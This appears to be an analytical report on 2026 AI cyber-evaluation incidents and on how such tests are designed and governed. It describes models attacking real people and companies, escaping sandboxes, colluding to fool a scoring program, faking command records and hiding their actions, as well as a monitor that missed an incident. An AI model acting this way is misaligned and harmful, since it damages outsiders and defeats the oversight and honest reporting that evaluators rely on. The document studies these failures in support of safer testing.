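AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of the behaviour on 23 October. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) describes AISI's method. Researchers gave Mythos 5 a summary of what it had done so far, then either let it continue or asked it whether continuing the attack would be harmful. They also edited the summary to state that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but this did not make the attacks less frequent. The model would agree that an attack was harmful and then carry it out.

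In its reasoning, Mythos 5 justified continuing by wrongly concluding that the targets were simulated. It never wrongly argued that they were real. AISI calls this "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model's reasoning is biased towards whatever lets it continue the task. These one-sided errors are good evidence for that reading, because a model that was merely confused about its surroundings should sometimes make the opposite mistake.

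Anthropic restarted the run from a particular point in the transcript. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of these replays, while three other models did so in 0 to 13%. The 83% applies to an agent that has already reached that point in a difficult run, so it is not the overall chance that Mythos 5 attacks someone during a test. Only 21% of the original runs included any unsanctioned action. The comparison with the other models is more informative because all of them started from similar conditions. AISI also found that other models carried out unauthorised attacks of this kind in simulated tests.

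AISI's edits to the summary changed the information the model had about its target. An explicit ban on contacting outsiders might work better instead, but instructions are unlikely to contain a model that accepts that an attack is harmful and proceeds anyway. A network block works regardless of what the model concludes about its surroundings.

### How much realism does a hacking test need?

AISI says it connected its agents to the internet so that they could download tools and to match the conditions of a capable human attacker. Downloading tools requires much less access than matching those conditions.

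| Network | What the agent can do | What the test misses |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, with stored copies of common tools | Use the tools the evaluator provided | Skill at finding unfamiliar tools |
| Reading allowed, posting blocked | Search and download | Use of outside accounts and services |
| Simulated websites and people | Attack or deceive invented targets | How real people and services respond |
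| Open internet | Everything a human attacker can do | Little, but outsiders bear the risk |

Read-only internet access would have been enough to get the tools. A list of approved websites would not have been enough as a safeguard, because GitHub hosts many of the tools an agent might want and was also where Mythos 5 made its attack. The controls have to allow downloading from a site but block publishing on it, and also check download requests for hidden data.

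A test without an open connection can understate the danger, because real attackers rent servers, create accounts and deceive employees. A government that relies on a low score from such a test may be badly prepared. But an evaluator can't measure how well an agent deceives real people without letting it try on people who have not agreed to take part, whereas a professional who tests a company's defences has the company's permission. AISI therefore could not properly use the extra realism that its open connection provided.

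Simulated targets avoid this problem but create another, because an agent that recognises a simulation may behave differently in it. Mythos 5 treated even real targets as simulated, which makes this effect hard to interpret. AISI has nevertheless moved towards using simulated targets. On 28 September it reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Simulations therefore let evaluators observe the behaviour without exposing anyone to it, although its rate may differ on the real internet.

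### The pause, and scores on either side of it

After the shutdown, AISI promised network controls for its cyber ranges, a monitor that can block actions as they happen, and checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. Staff must now justify internet access for each evaluation. AISI also searched older transcripts for similar behaviour, and had scanned about 40,000 by the time iTnews reported the incident.

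On 1 October AISI published *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained. The Astra results, published three days earlier, show that AISI had by then resumed testing models for dangerous hacking behaviour, at least in simulation. In August AISI had said that it intended METR to carry out an independent review and that the two were still discussing its scope. AISI had announced no findings from that review on its blog by 26 October, so outsiders have mainly AISI's own account of whether the new arrangements are adequate.

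These changes make it harder to track progress. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the model a step up from earlier ones, a judgement that depends on comparing results over time. In May, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed one range in 6 of 10 attempts and another in 3 of 10. If a later model completes the first range in 4 of 10 attempts under the new controls, it could be weaker or could have missed something it would have found online. Corrected prompts could raise scores. AISI is changing several conditions at once, so a before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects.

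The usual remedy is to rerun an old model under the new conditions and see how much its score changes. With only 10 attempts under the old conditions, however, a success rate of 6 in 10 has a standard error of about 15 points. Even if AISI repeated the test thousands of times under the new conditions, a difference of less than about 30 points would not be statistically significant. To detect a smaller difference, AISI would need more attempts with the internet open, which it now wants to avoid.

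A better option is for AISI to check the transcripts of past successes for steps that the new controls would block, such as opening an outside account. If the agents only downloaded tools that are still available, the old and new scores are roughly comparable. If many successes depended on blocked steps, AISI should start a new series of scores. The check can't show whether an agent would have succeeded without the blocked steps, but it needs no new runs and puts nobody at risk.

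### What a stopped run is worth

Consider a test of 100 runs in which the agent succeeds 40 times and fails 50 times, and operators stop the other 10 for safety. If all 10 would have failed, the success rate is 40%. If all 10 would have succeeded, it is 50%. Dropping them gives

40 / (40 + 50) = 44%

which again assumes that stopping is unrelated to ability.

AISI's case gives two opposing reasons to doubt this. Agents that leave the range because they can't find a way through would probably have failed, but the persistence that kept Mythos 5 looking for new routes could also help it solve the task legitimately.

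How an evaluator counts stopped runs can determine which of two models looks better. Suppose a second model succeeds in 44 of its 100 runs and never has to be stopped. It leads the first model by 4 points if stopped runs count as failures, roughly ties if the evaluator drops them, and trails by 6 if they count as successes. More runs don't settle the comparison, because they reduce the uncertainty due to chance but not the 10 points that come from the stopped runs. Allowing for chance, the first model's range of 40% to 50% widens to about 30% to 60% with 100 runs, and to 37% to 53% with 1,000 runs in the same proportions.

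The evaluator can narrow the range by looking at how far the agent had got before each stop. AISI's task had three environments. Suppose 8 of the 10 stopped runs had reached the third and the other 2 had made no progress. If three quarters of the uninterrupted runs that reached the third environment went on to succeed, the evaluator can expect about 6 more successes, which gives an estimate of 46%. This assumes that the stopped runs resembled uninterrupted runs that reached the same stage, which is more plausible than assuming that they resembled all uninterrupted runs.

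An evaluator can also save the state of a stopped run and continue it later on a closed network. The October replays show that a model can pick up a task partway through. Because the conditions have changed, the result belongs in a separate column, but it's better than guessing how the run would have ended.

Runs that AISI ended only because another agent had misbehaved need different treatment. The evaluator should repeat them from the beginning rather than drop them, because a sudden shutdown interrupts slow runs more often than fast ones. If half of all runs succeed after 4 hours and the rest fail after using their full 12, and new runs start at a steady rate, then three quarters of the runs in progress at any moment will fail, so dropping them would make the model look too capable.

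As with cheating, a customer can count a run as a failure if it was stopped because of an attack on an outsider, but an agency that wants to know what an attacker could do with the model needs the full range. Both also need to know how many runs were stopped, which is itself a result.

### Should the stopping rules come first?

A protocol can list in advance the events that end a run. This mainly saves time, because an operator who sees an agent write to a stranger can stop the run without judging how serious it is or finding a manager to decide, just as a doctor can act on an immediate hazard without waiting for a committee. A rule also protects the score, because an operator without one may be more patient with an agent that is 30 hours into an expensive run and close to capturing the flag. OpenAI has promised to review how it sets stop conditions for outside testing.

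A stopping rule written in advance can list only what people can imagine. AISI had never seen an agent try to manipulate real people, so a rule written in June could easily have covered attacks on outside computers but omitted friendly messages to a software maintainer. A strict rule also ends the run before the evaluator learns how far the agent would go. AISI discovered that Mythos 5 would try to hide what it had done only because the run continued after the first unsanctioned act.

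That knowledge is valuable, but obtaining it put strangers at risk, and evaluators can now study the same behaviour in replays and simulations. Evaluators also have less need to imagine what an agent might do if the rule describes the target instead of the method. "Stop the run if the agent contacts, uploads to or opens an account on any system outside the range" would have covered the false identities, the messages and Sol's outside accounts, although nobody had predicted them. The rule would have to exempt any downloading the task needs, and a badly drawn exemption could allow actions that should have stopped the run.

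Evaluators should therefore list in advance the events that require stopping a run. An operator must stop a run when a listed event occurs, and may also stop it for other reasons. Operators must give a written reason for any stop outside the list, because these stops are the most likely to reflect what they thought of the agent's chances.

These rules should be separate from rules that end a test to save money. AISI has released a tool called optstop that stops testing where an estimate is precise enough. That decision depends on the scores, so it can be made when the next batch of results arrives. A safety stop depends on what the agent is doing and has to happen immediately. The safety rule also has to specify how many runs to stop. Stopping one run is enough if the monitor blocked the agent's first message. If the agent has left accounts or instructions that others could find, as Mythos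 5 did, every run on that task should stop until staff have removed them.

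## Test environments that were not what they seemed: Irregular, Anthropic and OpenAI

AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, but agents in tests built by Irregular, a security company in Tel Aviv, had it by mistake, although their instructions said they had none. Some broke into the systems of real companies. The earliest known case dates from January 2026, and neither Irregular nor the developers whose models it tested noticed the problem until July.

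### A fictional company with a real website

Irregular tests models for developers before release. In one exercise, the model helps a malicious employee of a medium-sized company get into a database. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that its engineers gave the company a name they believed was fictional. They had done a background check, but it missed a little-known website with the same name. The instructions included this name and the internal addresses of the simulated target.

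The environment also had an open internet connection. Anthropic told its models in the prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access, but set no limits on where they could look for the flag. An agent that couldn't reach the simulated company could therefore find the real one online and mistake it for the target.

The internet connection was a more serious mistake than the matching name. Without the connection, the name could not have led agents to a real system, and agents also attacked real systems in exercises where no names matched. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said in November that staff had not configured the isolation controls for the tests, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). He also mentioned time pressure. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations.

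### What Anthropic found in 141,006 runs

Anthropic began searching its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Six of these runs, all in Irregular's exercises, led to break-ins at three organisations.

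| Model | What it did | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Broke into the company with the matching name and reached a database with several hundred rows of data | Recognised each time that the system was real, but continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems ran | Considered that the internet might be real, then decided it was simulated |
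| Internal research model (one run) | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

To publish its package, Mythos 5 needed an email address to register. After failing to get a phone number for the email account, it tried to find money to buy one. Early on, it had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It dismissed the possibility that the internet was real partly because the computers showed the year as 2026, which it treated as proof that the environment was simulated. One of the 15 systems, which belonged to a security company that scans new packages, leaked login details that Mythos 5 used to get into the company's database.

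The first search missed some transcripts. In August, while collecting material for METR to review, Anthropic found another set of runs with internet access. These included a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. The search found no further cases of similar severity.

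Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, and Irregular puts the rate at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. Neither figure measures how likely an agent is to attack a real company when it has the chance. Anthropic counted runs that could have had internet access, whether or not they did, and in many of them the agent may have found the simulated target easily. The rate could be much higher among agents that had internet access and could not find the simulated target.

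### One fault, four developers

Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that one of OpenAI's models had also been involved, and on 4 August OpenAI disclosed that the model had exploited a real website. Meta reported that an unreleased version of its Muse Spark 1.1 had accessed information and changed a website's database in early July. Google confirmed to the Wall Street Journal that a Gemini model had reached systems at three companies during a test in May. EconoTimes reported these details. ComplexDiscovery reported that an Irregular spokesperson attributed Meta's case to the same fault that Anthropic had disclosed.

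Irregular argues that the disclosures are not "materially separate incidents" because they stem from a single exercise. That does not fit Anthropic's account, in which each of the first three incidents occurred in a different fictional scenario. A common cause is plausible, since all of them required an open connection. But a customer who believed that only one exercise was affected might not check its other tests. The security news site The Record reports that Irregular gave no total number of incidents. It quotes the computer scientist Alan Woodward, who called Irregular's account "not what I think of as a technical report".

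### What such a score can measure

Suppose an evaluator runs an exercise 100 times, believing it to be offline. The agent captures the flag in 30 runs, but in 6 of those it downloaded a tool from the internet. In 5 of the failed runs, it gave up on the simulated target and used its remaining budget to attack an outside company. Without internet access, any of those 6 runs might have failed and any of those 5 might have succeeded, so the offline score could be anywhere from 24% to 35%.

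The measured 30% isn't a fair online score either, because an agent that believes it has no internet access may never try to use it. To correct the score, the evaluator would have to examine the harmless runs as well, since a downloaded tool can change a result without hurting anyone. Anthropic's July account describes the damage to outsiders but gives no corrected scores.

The break-ins show that these models can compromise a poorly defended company without human guidance. They are weak evidence of exceptional ability, because the agents exploited weak passwords and other basic flaws. Irregular says the website with the matching name lacked several common protections.

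It is harder to tell whether the runs reveal anything about intent. In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which is how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers want. It took a harsher view in September, after deciding that it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Anthropic now says the models showed biased reasoning, much like the motivated reasoning that AISI found in its own incident, and recklessness, meaning a willingness to risk harm to finish the task.

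Mythos 5 interpreted the same computer output differently in two situations, which is one piece of evidence for bias. Fresh copies of the model, shown each output separately, judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly identified the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. This gap probably exaggerates the bias, because the fresh copies were asked directly whether the output was real, while the agent often didn't say. The fresh copies also hadn't seen the rest of the run, in which Anthropic had told the agent that it was offline, and an agent has some reason to trust its evaluator.

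The evidence for recklessness is better because Anthropic changed one thing at a time. It replayed the run from just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, adding signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model still acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of replays, much as before. When Anthropic added a line saying that the connection led to the public internet, the model never published the package by its original route. Mythos 5 was willing to act when it thought the target might be real, but mostly not when it was told the internet was real, which suggests recklessness more than a wish to do harm.

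The replays also weaken the most reassuring result from July, that the newest of the three models had stopped by itself. In most replays of that run, the internal model continued its attack. Opus 4.7's behaviour is harder to excuse than that of the other models, because it had identified the company as real. It still treated the company as part of the exercise, and it attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

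The original runs therefore show that the behaviour can happen, but not how often or why. Each model faced a different situation, and because the prompt was false, it is hard to tell innocent mistakes from convenient ones. As with AISI's faulty prompts, only a controlled comparison could show how much the prompt contributed.

### The Hugging Face attack had a different cause

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems during an internal test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must turn a given software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had restricted the network, but the agents broke through the restrictions using a service that supplied software to their sandboxes. They also used this service to exchange messages, although OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from one another.

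Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked so they could fool it. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. Their instructions allowed only one method of solving each task, so their behaviour is harder to excuse than that of the agents in Irregular's tests.

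Faulty tasks still contributed. No model has solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), yet OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their message board. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of all the tasks are impossible by the intended method. Since that is more than 22%, either models solved some of these tasks another way or the estimate is too high.

A correct flag alone also did not prove that an agent could carry out the attack, because agents worked out how to generate the secret flags without solving the tasks. They did not use this method because they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained each flag, but METR understands that OpenAI had not included that check.

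METR had good evidence of which agents took part and what they did. Its researchers traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the actions that produced them, and estimated that they had slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. But the transcripts lacked timestamps for individual actions, and sandbox resets had erased some material. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained fake command records that agents had created while testing ways to deceive the scoring program. The fakes METR found were small and obvious, but it could not rule out more convincing ones.

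The text was too long for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and its analysis often favoured the attacking agents. METR's account of the agents' motives is therefore less certain than its counts. The agreed scope also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training and how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. METR could not question the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it.

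### A hundredfold drop under the production scaffold

After the attack, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model compromises computers outside its task during ExploitGym. OpenAI reports that this tendency "can drop over 100x" with the scaffold and system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user's request) of its products, compared with the lighter prompts it uses in research. OpenAI names ChatGPT's scaffold in one passage and the scaffold of its coding agent, Codex, in another, where it calls the experiments preliminary.

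The direction of the effect is plausible, because the Codex prompt tells the model to stay within bounds. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) cautions that the result applies to one evaluation and is not a general safety multiplier. OpenAI gives the ratio without the two rates or the number of runs behind it. If an evaluator sees no attacks in n independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence. If agents attack in 20% of runs with the research prompt, showing a hundredfold drop, to 0.2%, would take about 1,500 runs without an attack. If they attack in 2% of runs, showing the same drop, to 0.02%, would take about 15,000.

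OpenAI changed the scaffold and the prompt together, so nobody can tell which change mattered more. A full comparison would also report how many tasks the model solved under each set-up, because an agent that gives up sooner attacks fewer outsiders but also solves fewer hard problems.

Anthropic's replays suggest that the position of an instruction matters. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder to stay within the task was the last thing in its context, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. A rule given at the start of a 30-hour run might therefore lose its effect unless the scaffold repeats it. OpenAI's result doesn't contradict this, because its agents had the production prompt from the beginning, while Anthropic inserted its reminder when the model was already close to a harmful action.

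The lower rate is reassuring for customers, who use the production scaffold. It is less relevant to OpenAI's own research, where the attack happened without that scaffold. Evaluators measuring the most a model can do may still need the lighter scaffold, and should then expect more attempts to leave the sandbox.

### Stopping, repairing and starting again

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, as soon as it found suspicious transcripts in its review. It has since set requirements that outside partners must meet before they test unreleased models without cyber safeguards. These requirements rightly make partners responsible for their test conditions, but a partner that doesn't know its network is open could still say in good faith that it is closed. Anthropic also added monitors that can block an agent's actions as they happen, and it reports that these reliably catch the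 behaviour seen in the incidents.

OpenAI could have stopped much earlier. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to ExploitGym agents using the software service to exchange messages. The staff on call advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, after the service had failed, responders found that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI repaired it and resumed cyber tests on 7 July, although the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand why the message board mattered. The next day, agents were online again through the rebuilt service.

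The new arrangements address both failures. High-risk agents must now run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls, and OpenAI is removing most outbound connections. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI is also deciding in advance who may stop a test and who may approve restarting it.

Much of this depends on automatic monitoring of the models' reasoning, which OpenAI believes would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But one of Anthropic's monitors, which reviewed transcripts after the event, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that everything was simulated.

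### A record that can find the affected runs

When someone discovers a fault months later, the tester has to work out which runs it affected. A column in SC Media, a publication for security professionals, proposes that each run should leave a dated record, as a software release does. Five entries would do most of the work:

| Entry | What to record | What it would show later |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration version | An identifier for the exact environment, scaffold, prompt and safeguards | Which runs shared the fault |
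| Approver | Who allowed the run, and under what stated conditions | Whether the tester and customer had agreed on internet access |
| Network state | The intended policy and the result of an actual attempt to connect | Whether the agent could get online |
| Changes | Each change, its time, and the person or program that made it | When the fault began and ended |
| Transcripts | Complete copies with times for each action, stored where the agent can't alter them | What the agent did |

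The network entry has to record a measurement of whether the test environment can reach the internet. In Irregular's tests, an entry copied from the intended policy would have said "no internet access" even though the internet was reachable. An automatic attempt to reach a harmless outside address at the start of each run would have exposed the fault within seconds. That check would miss a route opened later in the run, like the one OpenAI's agents opened, so the record should also include every outward connection.

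Gertler and colleagues stress that a configuration can change within a run, since some agents edit their own tools and settings. A single version number would not record these changes. Exercises with invented companies also need a list of target names and the date when someone last checked them against real websites. Irregular plans to repeat such checks because people register new domains all the time.

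Anthropic found the January incident in August, about seven months later, so deleting transcripts after six months could have destroyed the evidence. But the transcripts may contain attack code and stolen passwords, so keeping them is also risky. The tester could restrict access to the full transcripts and keep the much smaller configuration record for longer.

### Should customers have a right to a search?

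The SC Media column proposes that contracts give customers two rights. The first is to be told when the tester finds a serious fault in a set-up used for their runs, even if the fault appeared in someone else's test. The second is to require the tester to search its past runs and report which ones were affected.

Irregular's case supports the first right. Anthropic told Irregular about the incidents on 27 July, and Irregular contacted OpenAI two days later. A large developer can expect such notice, but a small company that buys one test a year may not get it unless the contract requires it. The duty would be manageable because it covers only serious faults in a set-up used for the customer's own runs.

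A contractual right to a search would have been less useful to Anthropic, which had the transcripts and could search them itself, though its first search missed a set of runs. Such a right can't guarantee a better result if the tester never recorded which runs had internet access. It is worth having mainly because it gives testers a reason to record this from the start, when doing so is easy.

A tester also has an interest in finding few affected runs. The contract should therefore require it to state how many runs it searched, how it searched them and which records are missing. An independent reviewer could check a sample of the runs without showing one customer another's data. A deadline would help too, since even a complete answer is of little use to a developer that has already released the model.

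Neither right helps until somebody notices the fault, and neither would have applied to OpenAI's internal test, which had no outside tester. They also don't cover the companies the agents attacked, which have no contract with anyone involved. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the break-ins on their own. A contract could require the tester and the developer to search for affected outsiders and to agree in advance which of the two will notify them.

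## Who sets the protocol: developers, outside testers and governments

For the tests in Irregular's environments, Anthropic supplied the models and told them in the prompt that they were offline, while Irregular built the environments and their network connections. Two organisations often share control of a test like this. The developer has the stronger position, because nobody can test an unreleased model without the developer's permission. In the autumn of 2026, AISI lacked permission to test at least one important model. Most written rules on testing do not cover access.

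### Four ways to divide control

| Decision | Developer testing itself | Paid contractor | Government institute | Benchmark owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | OpenAI's internal hacking tests | Irregular | AISI | ARC Prize |
| Model version | Developer | Developer | Developer, which can refuse | Developer before release, owner afterwards |
| Safeguards | Developer | Developer | Institute asks, developer permits | Usually those of the product |
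| Budget and scaffold | Developer | Depends on the contract | Institute | Owner |
| Who can stop the test | Developer | Either side | Either side | Either side |
| Who can publish | Developer | Depends on the contract | Institute | Owner |

A developer that tests its own model can read the model's private reasoning, change one setting at a time and repeat a run as often as its budget allows. Anthropic's replays of Mythos 5 depended on this freedom. But the developer also decides which results to publish and whether to continue a worrying run. OpenAI listed Astra's score, obtained with its own scaffold, beside rivals' scores obtained with a different one, and its staff let a hacking test continue after the first alert in June.

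A contractor brings skills the developer may lack and can use one environment for several customers. A fault in that environment can then affect all of them, as Irregular's open connection affected models from four developers. The customer sets the deadline and decides whether to hire the contractor again, which gives the contractor a reason to finish quickly and avoid embarrassing the customer.

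A government institute doesn't rely on developers for business. In its first year, AISI also argued that state evaluators are better able to use national security information in their tests. AISI chose to connect its July test to the internet, ended the runs itself and published an account of its failure. But it could run the models without cyber classifiers only because their developers allowed it, and it has no legal right to test a model. When asked in Parliament in July 2025 whether the government would give AISI statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark replied that expert regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025).

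A benchmark owner applies one protocol to every model and can keep the questions secret. The US standards institute NIST started such a programme in July 2026. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, outside experts submit data and tasks, developers submit models, and NIST tests the models without letting anyone train on the data. The first tasks cover quantum science, genomics and public safety. Benchmarks like this are less suited to finding the most a model can do, partly because the owner rarely gets a version without safeguards.

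Real tests can combine these arrangements. The private company Scale AI worked with NIST to build DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes it as a new tool for government testing. METR fits none of the four columns. It takes no money from AI companies, only free access to their models, yet OpenAI had to approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication.

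The benchmark owner is usually the best choice to set the protocol for ranking models because it has no model of its own to promote. A developer is best placed to measure how much a single test condition affects the results. Whoever tests for dangerous abilities must be able to get the safeguards removed and still publish an unwelcome result. A government institute comes closest to that, as long as developers keep giving it their models.

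### Mythos 5.1 and the order of testing

On 16 June 2026 a British minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations that had access to both Mythos and Fable, two of Anthropic's most capable models, before their release (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The same month, the US government temporarily banned foreign users from Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

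AISI had not tested Claude Mythos 5.1 when Anthropic launched it on 1 September. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release tests. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, later wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had made clear no organisation outside the US had access. Anthropic did not publicly explain the decision. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of a Financial Times report, includes a company statement that it was working with the US government to widen access in the US and abroad as fast as possible. Some British officials suspected that the US government had asked Anthropic to withhold the model, but had no confirmation.

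Three weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold the models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* repeats the report, which the companies had not confirmed. Defending the request, a senior US official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". But AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release at the start of September. If the official's account is right, either US testers finished with Astra early enough to leave AISI time to test it before release, or the White House made an exception.

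In October the White House dropped its request after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, according to a Telegraph story cited in LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. LBC also attributes Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 to the request, which is plausible, but Politico's report concerned the later models. Narayan then announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models. In The Indian Express's account, he named only Gemini 4 Argon, made by Google, which was not one of the two companies in the dispute. His statement therefore doesn't show whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1 or the models released on 22 September. He also said Britain had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" when it relied on another country's technology.

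The US has an understandable reason to test first, since the developers are American and a new model may have abilities that nobody has measured. AISI loses little by testing second if the developer delays release until AISI has finished. But if the release date is fixed, each day of US testing leaves AISI one day less. If a model is finished 14 days before release, for example, ten days of US testing would leave AISI four.

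Leaving AISI out altogether does more damage. AISI tracks progress by testing successive models, and its new network controls already make it hard to compare this year's scores. If AISI misses a version of Mythos, it can't fill the gap by buying access later, because Anthropic offers the model only to approved partners. Leaving AISI out also removes a second check on the first tester's work. Anthropic's search of its transcripts missed a break-in that it found only while collecting material for METR.

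### Four days with Astra

SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, agreed with OpenAI that it would have five business days to examine Astra before its release. It narrowed its test to fit, then got only four days, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. SecureBio disclosed this under AEF-1, a voluntary standard in which evaluators answer questions about their working conditions and conflicts of interest. According to AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

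SecureBio's experience is common. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. METR's usual routine, including its review for cheating, takes at least one or two weeks.

An evaluator who is short of time can run fewer tasks or spend less effort on elicitation. Running a quarter of the tasks doubles the standard error, which readers can see if the report includes a confidence interval. Cutting back on elicitation usually lowers the score, and a confidence interval doesn't reflect this. A rushed test for dangerous abilities is therefore likely to make the model look safer than it is. A report on such a test should state how many days the evaluator had and what they left out, as SecureBio's disclosure did.

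Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that evaluators work in a rush because the companies "have all the bargaining power". An evaluator that turns down bad terms learns nothing about the model, and the developer can release the model anyway. Kokotajlo wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. Testing after release helps customers and later evaluators, but it comes too late to affect the decision to release.

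Evaluators depend on developers in other ways too. METR has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". Its office is in a research centre that also hosts some developers' staff, and some people on the project covered by the disclosure had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. METR controls its research methods and recently adopted a conflict of interest policy.

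Such ties would be difficult to avoid completely. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent checks on AI companies, estimates that the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked in nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government, expects that people with enough expertise will usually have had some contact with the companies. Disclosing these ties lets readers take them into account, but it doesn't give an evaluator more time for testing or a better version of the model.

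### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. On 29 September executives of six companies, including these two, signed a White House document that contains a voluntary pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

Anthropic announced the first partnership in the middle of the month, with the consulting firm Accenture, whose evaluators will have access similar to that of employees. Accenture was still the only partner named under the pledges around the end of September, when NPR described OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as interested in a similar arrangement.

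An evaluator embedded in the company could solve several problems that an outside tester can't. They could test a model during development instead of having only four days with the finished version. They could also count how many scaffolds the company tried before it published its best score, and read the runs it discarded. At OpenAI, an embedded evaluator might have seen the June alert about the ExploitGym agents and asked why the test was still running.

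Access to a model doesn't give an outside evaluator the power to stop a run or to publish without the company's permission. The access agreement has to grant both powers, and it should state what happens if the company and the evaluator disagree. Otherwise the evaluator may learn of a serious problem and be unable to act on it.

The choice of Accenture also weakens the arrangement. Accenture already works with another part of Anthropic to promote the company's AI tools to businesses, so a bad report on Claude could hurt Accenture's own sales. The firms did not address this conflict in their press releases, and Anthropic did not answer NPR's questions. A firm with no such business would be a better choice, or Accenture could at least keep its evaluators apart from its sales team and let an outsider check a sample of its reports.

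### NIST AI 800-2: a draft with nine practices

The US centre that writes guidance on AI evaluations published its main draft as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which is also the title of its official NIST page. The new name follows the wording of an executive order that tells agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

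The draft, NIST AI 800-2, which NIST published on 30 January 2026, covers tests that a computer can run and score automatically, including tests of agents. In July, months after the comment period ended, the International Network's document still linked to the January draft, and no final version seems to have appeared since.

The draft's nine voluntary practices cover choosing a test, running it and reporting the results. For the protocol, it gives evaluators four aims that can conflict: comparable results, conditions close to real use, reasonable cost and the best performance the purpose calls for. DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026), a French-language news item, cites the example of an agent limited to 500,000 weighted tokens. The limit keeps one system from winning by using more tokens. But AISI found in 2026 that raising such limits changes both agents' measured ability and how fast the best models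 appear to improve.

The draft advises evaluators to record settings such as temperature and reasoning effort, publish results for individual tasks alongside the total, and qualify their claims. It lists the release of transcripts as an emerging practice. These recommendations would have helped with several of the disputes over scaffolds and budgets.

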